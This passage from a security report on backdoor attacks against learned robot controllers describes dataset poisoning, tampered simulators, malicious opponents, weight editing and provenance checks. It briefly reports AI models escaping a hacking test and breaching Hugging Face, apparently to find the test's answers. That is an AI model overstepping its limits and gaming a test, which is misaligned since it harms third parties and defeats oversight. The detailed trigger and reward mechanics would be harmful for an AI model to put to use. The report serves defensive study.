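where r is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the return expected from the next scene onwards. Suppose the arm is carrying a part. Holding on earns −0.01 for the passing time, dropping the part earns −1, and to keep things simple the rest of the episode is worth 10 either way. Holding on then has a value of 9.99 and opening the gripper a value of 9, so the policy holds on. If the poisoned records give a reward of +1 for opening the gripper when the sticker is visible, that action appears to be worth 11. No honest record shows what happens when the arm drops a part next to a sticker, so nothing in the dataset corrects the estimate.

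Gong and colleagues tested this kind of poisoning in simulation on three walking or hopping robots and a lane-keeping car. They altered 10% of the recorded steps in each dataset, then trained policies with nine algorithms. In the table, the first column of losses compares poisoned policies with clean ones, and the second compares poisoned policies with and without the trigger, which appears for 20 steps in a row.

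| Task | Recorded steps in the dataset | Average loss, no trigger | Average loss, 20-step trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 2 million | 9.6% | 63.2% |
| Half-Cheetah (running robot) | 1 million | 0.3% | 53.9% |
| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | 1 million | 3.0% | 64.7% |
| Carla-Lane (driving) | 100,000 | 0.7% | 47.4% |

The researchers measured the triggered losses on a scale from the worst policy they trained to the best clean one. Twenty steps are 2% of a 1,000-step robot episode and about 10% of a typical driving episode, but the study's summary gives a single figure of 5%.

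In the robot tasks, showing the trigger for 20 separate single steps cut the return by 13 to 28%, while showing it for 20 consecutive steps cut the return by 54 to 65%. The robot could often recover from one bad action but not from a run of them.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the trigger harms policies trained on clean data, a control that the smolVLA results show to be necessary. When the trigger appeared on every 20th step, those policies lost 3.3% of their return and poisoned policies lost 27.4%, so most of the damage came from the backdoor rather than from the strange input itself.

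They conclude that none of the nine algorithms was immune. The averages support this, with losses of 44 to 65% per algorithm, but individual results vary widely. Implicit Q-learning drove the car well and lost only 9% when the trigger appeared. Another algorithm never properly learned the hopping task, so its tiny loss there is not evidence of resistance to poisoning.

The size of the effect is also in doubt. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) re-ran the attack in *CS-GBA* to compare it with their own. Under the 20-step trigger on Half-Cheetah, three algorithms lost only 2 to 3% of their return, whereas Gong and colleagues had reported losses of 52 to 59% for the same three. The original experiment is evidence that the method can work, but its percentages are not a reliable basis for predicting the damage to another controller.

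The false reward matters only if the algorithm learns values from rewards. Some offline policies instead treat an episode as a sequence and learn to predict its next action, much as a language model predicts the next word. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanTO*, varied the reward attached to the planted action in such models and found that it made almost no difference to whether the backdoor worked. Plain imitation, one of the nine algorithms that Gong and colleagues tested, ignores rewards and still lost an average of 60% under the 20-step trigger. Checking the rewards is therefore useful only for some training methods, so the reviewer needs to know which one the developer used.

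### What an inspector would see

The four studies produce records that look quite different from one another.

| Poisoned record | What it looks like | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Locked arm (Bühler and Schutera) | A strange word in the instruction, a still picture for 15 seconds, the same action at every step | Watching the video, or plotting the actions |
| Different task (Huang and colleagues) | A smooth, successful run with an extra object in the scene | Comparing the video with the instruction |
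| Marked frame (Kalra and colleagues) | Normal driving, with a small red square in the corner of some images | Noticing that the square always accompanies the same action |
| False reward (Gong and colleagues) | A few changed sensor values or a small white patch, a harmful action, a good reward | Recalculating the reward, or replaying the action |

Some of these records resemble ordinary faults. A frozen camera also produces a still picture, and a careless contributor can attach the wrong instruction to a good demonstration. A repeated pattern suggests poisoning. One frozen episode is probably a technical problem, but three whose instructions all contain the same meaningless word call for an investigation. Five demonstrations with the wrong instruction might be labelling errors, but an inspector should be suspicious if the robot picks up the same cup in all five.

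Replaying the recorded actions, a check from the previous section, exposes only some of these poisoned records. Huang and colleagues ran the planted task in a simulator, recorded the runs, and confirmed that the actions could be replayed, so their demonstrations would pass. Gong and colleagues edited stored steps without running the robot again, so the observation recorded after an edited step still comes from the original action. Replaying the altered action should produce a different observation.

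In the three robot tasks, each observation is a list of 11 or 17 numbers describing positions and speeds, so there is no video to watch. The trigger changes three of these numbers. An inspector would have to compare each step with its neighbours, or recalculate the reward from the robot's recorded motion. Recalculation works only if the supplier provides the reward formula with the data.

The marked driving frames are harder to judge one at a time because each shows a correct action in a real scene. The square covers 9 of the image's 9,216 pixels. Someone looking at a single frame might take the square for a display fault, and only comparing many frames would reveal its link to acceleration.

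### Does the number or the share decide?

Bühler and Schutera extrapolate their result to the 22,900 community episodes used to train the public smolVLA checkpoint. They leave open whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the episodes or only a certain number. A 1% share would be about 230 episodes, but three might still be enough if the number is what matters.

The earlier arithmetic shows what each possibility depends on. The table again assumes 2.56 million draws and episodes of equal length.

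| Clean episodes | Poisoned episodes | Poisoning rate | Trigger episodes with the wrong action | Poisoned records drawn in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 3 | 0.93% | 3 of 3 | about 24,000 |
| 22,900 | 3 | 0.013% | 3 of 3 | about 340 |
| 22,900 | 230 | 0.99% | 230 of 230 | about 25,000 |

In the larger dataset, the three poisoned episodes still give the trigger one consistent meaning, but training samples them far less often. If the developer trains 71 times longer to match the larger dataset, training again draws the three episodes about 24,000 times in total. The share of poisoned episodes should therefore matter more when the length of training is fixed, and their number should matter more when training grows with the data.

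A larger dataset is also more likely to contain the trigger by accident. If a blue cup appears in one ordinary episode in 1,000, a set of 320 episodes will probably contain none, but a set of 22,900 will contain about 23, all showing the correct action. Three poisoned episodes would then be only 12% of the 26 with a blue cup. Ordinary episodes don't dilute a trigger that is an invented word, because honest contributors never use it.

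None of the robot experiments shows whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned records or on their share of the dataset. Bühler and Schutera kept the clean data fixed, so the number and the share rose together. Kalra and colleagues also varied the share within one dataset. Huang and colleagues ran all their main tests at 1% and compared several poisoning rates on only one set of simulated tasks. The best evidence comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models of every size they tested, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. A hundred documents failed to do so. Until someone runs the equivalent test on robot policies, a reviewer has no good reason to treat a very low poisoning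 rate as safe.

The number of poisoned episodes the attacker needs also determines how well a spot check works. Suppose an inspector opens 1,000 random episodes from the larger dataset and recognises every poisoned one. If the attacker needed 230, the sample will contain about ten of them. If three were enough, the inspector has only a 12.5% chance of finding even one. The smaller dataset is much easier to check, since one person can watch all 323 episodes in about 80 minutes.

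## How simulators, other agents and pretrained parts can carry a trigger

A policy that learns by trial and error produces its own experience as it trains, so an attacker has no fixed dataset to edit in advance. The attacker must either tamper with something that shapes this experience, such as the training software or the simulator, or change the finished model after training. The table lists attackers by their access to the training run, from the most to none.

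| Route | What the attacker controls | What they can change during training | What stays honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering rewards and observations | The training computer | Observations, rewards and sometimes actions | The simulator |
| Supplying a software component | A library that the team installs | Whatever passes through that library | The simulator and the team's own code |
| Supplying the simulator | The simulator's code | What the policy observes and what its actions do | The reward formula, if the team's own code calculates the rewards |
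| Supplying an opponent or traffic agent | That agent's behaviour | Only that agent's own moves | The simulator, the rewards and the training software |
| Editing finished weights | The model file | Nothing | Everything used in training |

Only the first route requires an attacker to control the training computer. In the other four, the team itself may install or download the tampered part.

### Altering rewards and observations

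Research on backdoors in reinforcement learning began with an attacker who has nearly full access. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) imagined that the attacker is an outside provider whom a company pays to train its policy. They also considered a weaker attacker who can change observations and rewards in the training environment but not the policy's choices. In the targeted version of both attacks, the trigger was a small patch in the corner of the screen. When the patch was visible, the policy earned a bonus for the planted action and a penalty for any other.

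They tested this on six Atari video games and needed to alter as few as 20,000 of 80 million training observations, or 0.025%. In Breakout, the player loses a life when the ball gets past the paddle. With the patch on screen, the backdoored policies lost a life after an average of 24 to 26 observations, compared with 723 for a clean policy. Without the patch, they lasted 621 to 660 observations and the clean policy lasted 613, so ordinary play would not have revealed the backdoor. The weaker attacker did about as much damage as the stronger one.

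A fixed bonus doesn't always work. Suppose the arm sees the yellow sticker while carrying a part. If opening the gripper earns a bonus of 1 but dropping the part reduces later reward by 3, the arm learns to hold on. The attacker can raise the bonus, but *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves that for some tasks no fixed bonus is large enough. In one of its two small example problems, ignoring the trigger leads to later rewards that outweigh the bonus, whatever its size. In the other, the bonus makes a slow route earn more reward than a fast one, so the policy also performs worse in ordinary use and the buyer may notice.

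Their own attack, also called SleeperNets, adjusts each false reward to cancel whatever the policy would earn or lose afterwards. The value of a scene with the trigger then becomes

$$V(\delta(s)) = \pi^{+}(a^{+} \mid \delta(s)),$$

which is simply the probability that the policy takes the planted action. The value is highest when the policy always takes that action, however much damage follows. Scenes without the trigger keep their original value, so an algorithm that maximises return learns the ordinary task and the backdoor together.

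SleeperNets reached a 100% attack success rate in six simulated tasks, including highway merging, car racing and Bitcoin trading. The poisoned policies earned at least 96.5% of a clean policy's return. A fixed-bonus attack based on TrojDRL succeeded 57% of the time in highway merging and 73% in car racing. In car racing, it also cut the ordinary return to about a quarter of the clean level.

But the false rewards can become conspicuously large. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) reports that in the game Q*bert, where true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two older attacks inserted rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5. A checker can catch these by flagging any reward outside the range of the reward formula. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range automatically, which can make both attacks fail.

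An example shows why clipping helps. Suppose the honest action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and each step's reward counts for 99% as much as the one before. The honest action is then worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99), or 99. If clipping caps each reward at 1 and the planted action ends the episode, the attacker can make the planted action worth at most 1. Forcing the policy to try the planted action more often doesn't help the attacker, because that doesn't change what the action is worth.

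Adversarial inception gets around this limit by changing the recorded action. Suppose the arm held on to its part, finished the job and earned a good return. The attacker alters the stored episode so that the arm appears to have opened its gripper beside a sticker and then finished the job anyway. The genuine reward is now attached to an action the arm didn't take. Rathbun and colleagues report a 100% success rate in several environments, with little loss of ordinary performance and rewards that stayed in range. Their tests included Atari games, simplified driving and the defence of a computer network. The method relies on a fixed set of actions, and extending it to continuous ones, such as joint speeds, would take further research.

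A checker can usefully compare the stored action with the executed one. The simulator or robot can keep its own log of every command it receives, on a machine that the training computer cannot write to. If that log has "hold" where the training record has "open", somebody or something changed the record after the event. For the two older attacks, the checker compares each stored reward with the range the reward formula allows, or recalculates the reward.

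### Supplying a software component

An attacker who cannot break into the training computer may still get code onto it by publishing a library that the team installs. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a standard component that handles the policy's experience during training. Developers tend to treat such components as finished tools and seldom read their code.

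Retraining a suspect policy from scratch removes the backdoor only if the team first replaces the component that introduced it. Otherwise, the new policy learns through the same component and acquires the same backdoor, even if the team also changes the design of the neural network.

In tests on six Atari games, Vyas and colleagues found that the policies took the planted action in 23 to 100% of triggered steps. The rate was above 96% in three games and below a third in the other three. Even at the lowest rate, 23% in Space Invaders, the policy lost 78% of its return. Without the trigger, performance ranged from 76 to 100% of the clean level, so a careful acceptance test might have raised questions about the policy that scored 76%.

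These results come from video games, but tampered libraries are an established problem in ordinary software. In one case, attackers published a malicious package called torchtriton, and the installer for a test version of the PyTorch machine-learning library downloaded it instead of the genuine one.

A team can record the observations and rewards as they leave the simulator, and again as the learning algorithm reads them. A component that only stores and passes on data should deliver exactly what it received. Some training software also rescales images or rewards, so the team needs to document those steps and apply them to the simulator's record before comparing the two. Any remaining difference is a fault, which may be accidental or planted.

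### Supplying the simulator

Many robot simulators only receive an action and return the next observation, while the team's own code calculates the reward. A malicious simulator author therefore cannot see or change the rewards, which rules out the attacks described so far. Rathbun and colleagues developed an attack called Daze to test whether a backdoor was still possible.

In the arm's case, the tampered simulator occasionally shows the policy a yellow sticker. If the policy responds by opening the gripper, the simulated arm still keeps hold of its part and the episode continues as usual. If the policy does anything else, the simulator ignores its commands and moves the arm at random for a few steps before returning control.

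Suppose the arm's expected return is 10 if the policy follows the trigger but only 6 if it ignores the trigger, because the random movements waste time and sometimes drop the part. Both figures come from the team's own reward formula. The policy therefore learns to open the gripper, which drops the part on the real arm. Recalculating the rewards can expose some poisoned datasets, but it would not reveal a problem here because nobody changed a reward.

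Daze depends on random actions being worse than well-chosen ones, which is true of almost any machine that needs a controller. Under that assumption, Rathbun and colleagues proved that any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator always takes the planted action when the trigger appears, and is also optimal in the untampered simulator. Training the policy more thoroughly therefore offers no protection.

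Daze was tested on three standard simulated robots and two tasks created for the study. The trigger appeared in 1% of training steps. The last column gives the share of steps in which the policy had lost control.

| Simulated task | Attack success rate | Ordinary return with Daze | Ordinary return when clean | Training steps without control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah (running robot) | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 | 2.0% |
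| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 | 0.3% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 | 0.2% |
| Intersection (wheeled robot) | 92.3% | 227 | 238 | 2.3% |
| Waiter (mobile robot with a plate) | 93.2% | 393 | 441 | 1.7% |

Most of the differences in ordinary return were no larger than the variation between training runs. In the first three tasks, the trigger was an extra number in the observation that served only as a signal. This makes it easier to learn than a trigger the controller has to pick out of a camera image.

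The other two tasks used depth-camera images, and the trigger was a plus-shaped object. The researchers also tried these policies on real robots. In Intersection, a small wheeled robot called a Turtlebot must wait for a second one before crossing. Without the trigger, it waited and crossed safely. When the researchers hung a plus-shaped piece of foam in its view, it accelerated and hit the other robot. In Waiter, a larger Fetch robot carries a ball on a plate to a table. With the foam in view, it spun left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

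The evidence from the real robots consists of videos and of speed recordings from two runs per task. It shows that a backdoor learned in a simulator can work on a physical machine, but not how often it does. The conditions also favoured the attack, because the researchers built the simulated and real test areas to match closely and surrounded both with plain walls.

The checker's best measurement is the difference between commanded and executed actions. At each step, the team records the policy's command and the simulated machine's state before and after it. The team then replays the command from the same starting state in a trusted simulator and compares the results. During a Daze attack, the machine sometimes moves in ways the policy didn't command and sometimes doesn't respond to a command at all.

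An attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs on the factory floor, but it has to appear during training or the policy cannot learn it. If it appears in 1% of steps, a sample of about 300 steps has a 95% chance of including it at least once, by the rule of thumb from the first section. At TrojDRL's rate of 0.025%, the sample would need about 12,000 steps. Both samples are small for a simulator, so examining one from the real training run is practical.

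Many benign simulators also deliberately disturb actions and observations to prepare a policy for worn motors and noisy sensors. A simple comparison would flag all of these disturbances. The team can ask the simulator's supplier to log each one, then look for mismatches that the logged disturbances don't account for, especially if they follow the same visual feature. Rathbun and colleagues expect this to be difficult to do without many false alarms. As an immediate precaution, they recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code the team can read, although they warn that reading it is not foolproof.

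World models, which can replace a simulator, carry a similar risk. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that an attacker can compromise a robot policy through the world model used to train it.

### Why a safety limit in training is not enough

*Constrained reinforcement learning* gives the policy a second score, the cost, which counts unwanted events such as dropped parts. Training then looks for the highest return whose average cost stays below a limit d:

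$$\text{maximise average return, subject to average cost} \le d.$$

The safety limit does not rule out a planted action that drops parts, because the algorithm can count only the drops that occur in training. In a simulator with Daze, opening the gripper beside the sticker drops nothing, while ignoring the sticker leads to random movements that do drop parts. The limit therefore pushes the policy towards the planted action, as the reward does.

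With adversarial inception, the stored cost is also zero, because the arm actually held on to its part. In an attack like TrojDRL, the planted action takes place in training and its cost counts, but an event that occurs in one step out of 4,000 has little effect on an average over thousands of steps.

The SleeperNets attack reached 100% success on a car-navigation task from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the policy with an ordinary algorithm, so the result does not measure how well a policy trained with a constrained algorithm would resist the attack. A safety limit still helps against ordinary faults, and a checker can test it by measuring the safety cost of each action in a trusted simulator instead of relying on the costs recorded in training.

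### Supplying an opponent or traffic agent

Some policies learn alongside other agents. A driving policy, for example, needs other cars to react to, and a team may save time by downloading ready-made agents to drive them. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) asked whether such an agent could plant a backdoor in the learner using only actions the environment allows, without touching the learner's observations, rewards or software. They call this attack a supply-chain backdoor, or SCAB.

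The supplied agent plays normally most of the time. Occasionally it performs the trigger, which in the main tests meant doing nothing for four steps. If the learner happens to respond with the planted moves, the agent starts to lose on purpose. In Pong it avoids the ball, and in Boxing it stops punching and moves its head into the learner's fist. The learner scores points under the game's normal rules and learns to associate the pause and its own response with winning. Any opponent who knows about the pause can later use it to prompt the planted moves.

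The researchers tested three two-player Atari games with two training algorithms and two kinds of neural network. The agent had a 3% probability of starting a trigger. The second column below covers all four combinations of algorithm and network. The last two columns cover only one combination, a network with long-term memory trained with PPO, a common algorithm.

| Game | Attack success rate | Loss of return, trigger in 10% of steps | Loss of return, trigger in 30% of steps |
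|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 31 to 48% | 47% | 74% |
| Boxing | 34 to 91% | 18% | 84% |
| Surround | 53 to 84% | 50% | 92% |

The headline result of *Fox in the Henhouse* is that poisoning 3% of experience gives over 90% success and cuts returns by 80%. Only Boxing with this memory network passed 90%, and the abstract of the 2026 conference version calls that figure a "peak". Returns fell by more than 80% only when the opponent performed the trigger for 30% of the game. Networks with long-term memory were more vulnerable in every game, probably because the planted moves are rewarded after a delay.

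The backdoor also lowered the policy's score against a normal opponent. In one Pong set-up, the clean policy scored 18.9 points and the poisoned one 15.3. With a trigger probability of 5%, the poisoned policy's score fell to 12.2. At 1% it was 18.8, almost the same as the clean policy's, but the trigger worked only a third of the time.

These games differ greatly from real control because the player chooses from a few buttons and there is no friction, sensor delay or physical damage. Liu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a driving scene but ran no driving experiment. They did test one game with continuous movements, in which two simple agents push against each other. The trigger worked 78% of the time, but the policy's ordinary return fell from −24.4 to −42.7, which a buyer with a clean baseline would have noticed. It is unclear how a car in traffic would reward a learner. It could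 perhaps give way, but that may be worth much less to the learner than a point lost by the opponent in Pong.

Another 128,000 steps of training against honest opponents reduced the backdoor's success rate in Surround only from 83% to 70%. The backdoor also survived when the learner trained against a variety of opponents, so adding a few trustworthy agents is not a sufficient defence.

Averages over the whole training run can hide the problem. Liu and colleagues compared clean and attacked runs at a trigger probability of 1% and concluded that the scores, game lengths and training errors looked alike, although their figures show that attacked games of Surround lasted 48% longer on average. Even so, a team that has only trained with the supplied agent has no clean run for comparison.

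A more direct test is to put the supplied agent in the same situation many times, vary only what the learner does next, and record the agent's score over the following steps. A sound opponent may lose a point after a good move by the learner, but it should not start losing because the learner stood still. For a traffic agent, the checker would record how often it brakes or gives way after each of the learner's manoeuvres.

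Extra program logic in the delivered agent is another clue. SCAB needs code that tracks the score and switches between playing to win and playing to lose, and an ordinary neural network does not contain such code. A team that expected a plain network but received extra logic should ask what it is for.

### Editing finished weights

The last attacker needs no access to the training run. Anyone who can replace a neural network's model file can change its *weights*, the numbers set by training. Vyas and colleagues placed a backdoor in trained policies by changing their weights, without using any training, validation or test data. This takes minutes on a graphics processor. An attacker could then upload the altered file to a public site under a name similar to the original's.

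In the same six Atari games, the edited policies took the planted action in at least 99% of triggered steps and lost 73 to 100% of their return. Without the trigger, they kept 85 to 100% of their original performance, with no change in three games. An audit of the datasets, simulator and training software would find nothing wrong, because all of them were clean.

If the developer still has the original file, the checker can compare the distributed copy with it directly. Even a single changed weight will show up, without running the policy in a game or on a robot. The developer should therefore keep a copy of the original, or at least a digital fingerprint of it, where the distributor cannot alter it. If neither exists, the buyer can only examine the policy's behaviour and internal workings.

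## Verifying where data and models came from

Before using a dataset, simulator, software library or trained model, a team can check that its copy matches the original. Suppose a company pays a teleoperation firm for 2,000 episodes of a robot arm picking up metal parts. The firm uploads the videos and tables of joint angles to a public site, along with a policy it has trained on them. The company has to verify that the files came from the firm and that nobody changed them on the way.

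### Fixing the version and comparing the hash

The team first records the dataset's exact revision, as it does for the inventory, and keeps its own read-only copy. On Hugging Face's Hub, every saved change has its own identifier, and a download that specifies the identifier returns the files as they were at that revision. Fixing the revision means that the reviewer who watches the episodes and the engineer who trains on them a week later are using the same ones, but it proves nothing about the episodes themselves.

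The next step is to compare *cryptographic hashes*, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one joint angle in one episode flips about half of those bits, and the chance that an altered file keeps its old hash by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Nobody has published a way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. So if the buyer's hash matches the one the firm calculated, the two files are identical for all practical purposes.

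The reliability of the comparison depends on where the expected hash came from. An intruder who can replace the files on a website can usually replace a hash posted beside them, so the firm should send its hashes separately, for example with the signed contract.

Hashes also protect datasets that consist of links. Some large image-caption datasets, the kind used to train a VLA's underlying model, contain web addresses instead of images. When a domain expires, whoever buys it can change what later users download. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, calls this *split-view poisoning*. It estimates that an effective attack costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for a dataset called COYO-700M. If the curator stored a hash of each image when compiling the list, users can detect a later swap by comparing hashes.

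A hash does not protect against false material that was already in the data when the curator calculated the hash. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its text at known times, so a malicious editor can change pages just beforehand. The snapshot's hash would still match, because it was calculated after the edits. The NSA cites an estimate that such edits could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia.

Harmless processing also changes hashes. If the team recompresses the firm's videos, none of the new files will match the old hashes. The team then has to record the original hash, the conversion program and the new hash so that someone else can repeat the conversion.

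### What a signature adds

Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but not who made them. To sign its delivery, the firm creates a pair of linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to customers. It lists the name and hash of every file in a manifest, M, and uses the private key to calculate a signature σ from the manifest's own hash, H(M):

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}\big(k_{\text{private}},\, H(M)\big).$$

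The buyer compares every file with the manifest and then calculates

$$\text{Verify}\big(k_{\text{public}},\, H(M),\, \sigma\big),$$

which returns "true" only if someone holding the private key signed exactly this manifest. One signature therefore covers all 2,000 episodes, and the buyer will notice any file that somebody has added, removed or altered.

The buyer also needs to know that the public key belongs to the firm. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine-learning files, describes how the signing framework Sigstore handles this. Sigstore packages the signature with a public key or with certificates, which link a key to an identity, and combines them with a *transparency log*, a public record of signatures. A firm that watches the log can discover if someone else has signed in its name. These measures don't help a buyer who accepts a key from an impostor's page, because the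 impostor's files will verify against the impostor's key.

The main limit of this check is that it cannot detect false data added before the firm signs. Suppose one of the firm's operators records six false episodes on 20 February, each of which opens the gripper beside a yellow sticker. The firm signs the whole delivery on 3 March, and a week later the buyer finds that every hash matches and the signature is valid. Both results are correct, but training on the delivery can still plant a backdoor. The check would have failed if an intruder had added the same six episodes to the website on 5 March.

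A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since someone with the private key signed them. That person may have stolen the key, and even its rightful owner may have signed untrustworthy episodes. The NSA similarly warns that content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits, cannot on their own show whether the content is true.

Signing earlier leaves less time for undetected changes. The recording computer could sign each episode as soon as the operator finishes it, using a key issued to that operator. Anyone at the firm who edited the joint angles afterwards would invalidate the signature, and an investigator could trace a false episode to one person's key. Signing would not stop the operator from guiding the arm wrongly on purpose.

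### Reading the change history

The change history lists which account changed which files, and when. In the firm's delivery, a reviewer would expect large uploads soon after each recording session. A change three weeks later that affects only six episodes, or only the reward column, needs an explanation.

Author names in the history are weak evidence by themselves. Git, the version-control system behind many of these sites, lets users type in any author name, so a reviewer also needs a signature on the change. The history may also begin too late, as it does for the hackathon recordings that Hugging Face's staff uploaded. A signature on that upload would not show whether the recordings had been edited beforehand.

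Buyers can keep a better history of their own copy of the data. The NSA recommends an append-only record, in which nobody can rewrite old entries unnoticed, and says the person who makes each revision should sign it. The agency also recommends verifying the database's certificate before every training run, and stopping to audit the data if the check fails.

### Files that can run code

A policy's weights are only numbers, but some file formats can also hold instructions. Loading a file in Python's pickle format, which many PyTorch models use, can run code hidden in it. The safetensors format stores only arrays of numbers and a description of them, so loading the weights doesn't run code from the file. The buyer should ask the firm for safetensors, and should not run any accompanying script until somebody has read it. Datasets need the same care. Robot episodes can be stored as ordinary tables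 and video files, which don't need a custom loading program.

A safe file format protects the computer from code that could alter observations and rewards during training, but it doesn't make the policy safe. Vyas and colleagues planted backdoors in Atari policies by editing their weights, and a safetensors file could store those policies just as it stores clean ones.

A file format that holds only weights makes one of the earlier attacks easier to see. A supplier could not hide the program logic of Liu and colleagues' game opponents in such a file and would have to deliver it as separate code, which the buyer can read.

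### A bill of materials

The results of these checks belong in one document. A *software bill of materials*, or SBOM, lists a program's components and how they depend on one another. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, argued in 2023 that AI models and their data belong in such lists, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a minimum set of entries for AI systems, in seven groups. The entries for a model include its version, producer, hash and *lineage*, meaning the earlier models it was developed from. *AIBOM Fields Explained*, a guide by the software company Redwerk, lists ten entries for each dataset, including its hash, its provenance and any other datasets it depends on.

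The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group distinguishes the author of the list from the producer of the component, so the buyer can write the list even if the firm never did. If a producer gives no version number, the author should enter "unknown" so that the person approving the controller can see where the evidence stops.

The list can contain correct hashes for both the 2,000 episodes and the firm's policy without proving that the policy was trained on those episodes. Retraining on the same data usually gives slightly different weights, so the buyer can't expect to reproduce the policy file exactly. The buyer has to rely on the firm's account of which data it used. That account may be as incomplete as the dataset field on the smolVLA checkpoint's page, and a signed list with the same omission would still pass every check.

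Public models often come without even a partial statement of their origins. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study of licences, examined the records of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Only 7.1% of the records listed training datasets, and 29.6% listed a base model. In a sample of 3,338 datasets, 34.7% had no README, the file that normally explains what a dataset contains. A buyer who starts from a model without this information can record its hash but little about the data and models it was built from.

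### Which attacks these checks stop

The table applies the checks to the attacks described so far. It assumes that the genuine publisher signs its files, which many do not.

| Attack | Stopped? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder edits episodes or rewards after signing | Yes | The files no longer match the signed manifest |
| A distributor edits a finished model's weights | Yes | The file no longer matches the developer's hash |
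| An impostor publishes an altered model under a similar name | Yes | The impostor cannot produce the real publisher's signature |
| A fake package replaces a software library | Yes | The package fails a comparison with the expected hash |
| A supplier's operator records false demonstrations | No | The supplier signs them with the rest |
| A volunteer uploads poisoned episodes to a public collection | No | The history leads at best to an account name |
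| The author of a simulator or library builds in a trigger | No | The author's signature is genuine |
| A supplied opponent rewards the planted moves | Partly | A weights-only file keeps out hidden program logic, but not behaviour stored in the weights |
| Someone alters rewards inside the training computer | No | The checks cover the files before training uses them |

Signatures and hashes let a buyer detect tampering by outsiders after the publisher has finished the files. The people who recorded the data or wrote the simulator did their work earlier, so the buyer needs other evidence about it.

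### Tampering on public hubs

In early May 2026, an account called Open-OSS copied the description of a genuine OpenAI privacy filter and published a fake model under the same name on Hugging Face. About 18 hours later, the fake topped the site's trending list, with roughly 244,000 recorded downloads. On 7 May, the security firm HiddenLayer found that the model's loading script installed data-stealing software, and Hugging Face disabled the repository. Users could have detected the fake by checking the publisher's account, but its popularity was not evidence of where it came from. A safe weight format would not have protected anyone who ran the script.

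Two months later, between 9 and 13 July, intruders broke into Hugging Face itself (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test of their hacking ability. They were apparently looking for the test's answers.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attackers got in through a malicious dataset that made the company's processing software run code, then collected credentials and moved into several internal systems. The company has closed the routes they used. Any team that automatically processes uploaded robot data could face the same kind of attack, even if it never loads the model files.

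Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It also verified that its published packages and container images (ready-to-run software bundles) were clean. In a fuller account on 27 July, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it reported that the attackers accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test. The company said no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

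These findings are reassuring, but they depend on the logs and machines that investigators could examine. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that the attackers obtained write permissions, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped. He adds that the company ruled out database writes only for the machines it examined. A robotics team that had recorded its datasets' hashes before 9 July could compare them with the current files to check whether its data had changed. Without earlier hashes or copies, a team has to rely on the company's investigation.

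In both incidents, hostile code ran on somebody's computer. Neither involved a control policy that misbehaved in service because of poisoned training data, so they do not help to estimate how often that happens. Such a case would also be harder to recognise, because poisoned episodes are ordinary video and numbers, with no malicious script for a scanner to find, and a robot that drops a part may appear to have a routine fault.

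### Official guidance and actual practice

The NSA issued its guidance in May 2025 together with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers data at six stages of an AI system's life, as defined by the US standards agency NIST, from planning to monitoring in operation. Besides hashes and signatures, it recommends that buyers consider requiring dataset and model suppliers to certify formally that their products contain no *known* compromised data. Such a certificate would give the teleoperation firm a clear responsibility, but it would not cover six false episodes that the firm's managers knew nothing about. The agencies warn that even trusted curators have difficulty detecting subtle edits.

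Some of the advice fits backdoors poorly. The agencies suggest adding clean data so that it outnumbers a small number of poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. In Souly and colleagues' experiments on language models, far more clean text did not stop the backdoor, which gives reason to doubt this approach. The guidance also treats an abrupt change in performance as a sign of attack and a gradual one as a sign of drift, a slow change in the incoming data, but a backdoored policy may show neither until the trigger appears.

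ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency's announcement of the G7 document, describes the G7 entries as what people can reasonably expect from a bill of materials for AI. The entries are voluntary, although national laws may require some of the same information. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published on 29 July with agencies from other countries, updates the 2021 general list for software. The G7 entries add to a general list of this kind, so a learned controller needs both.

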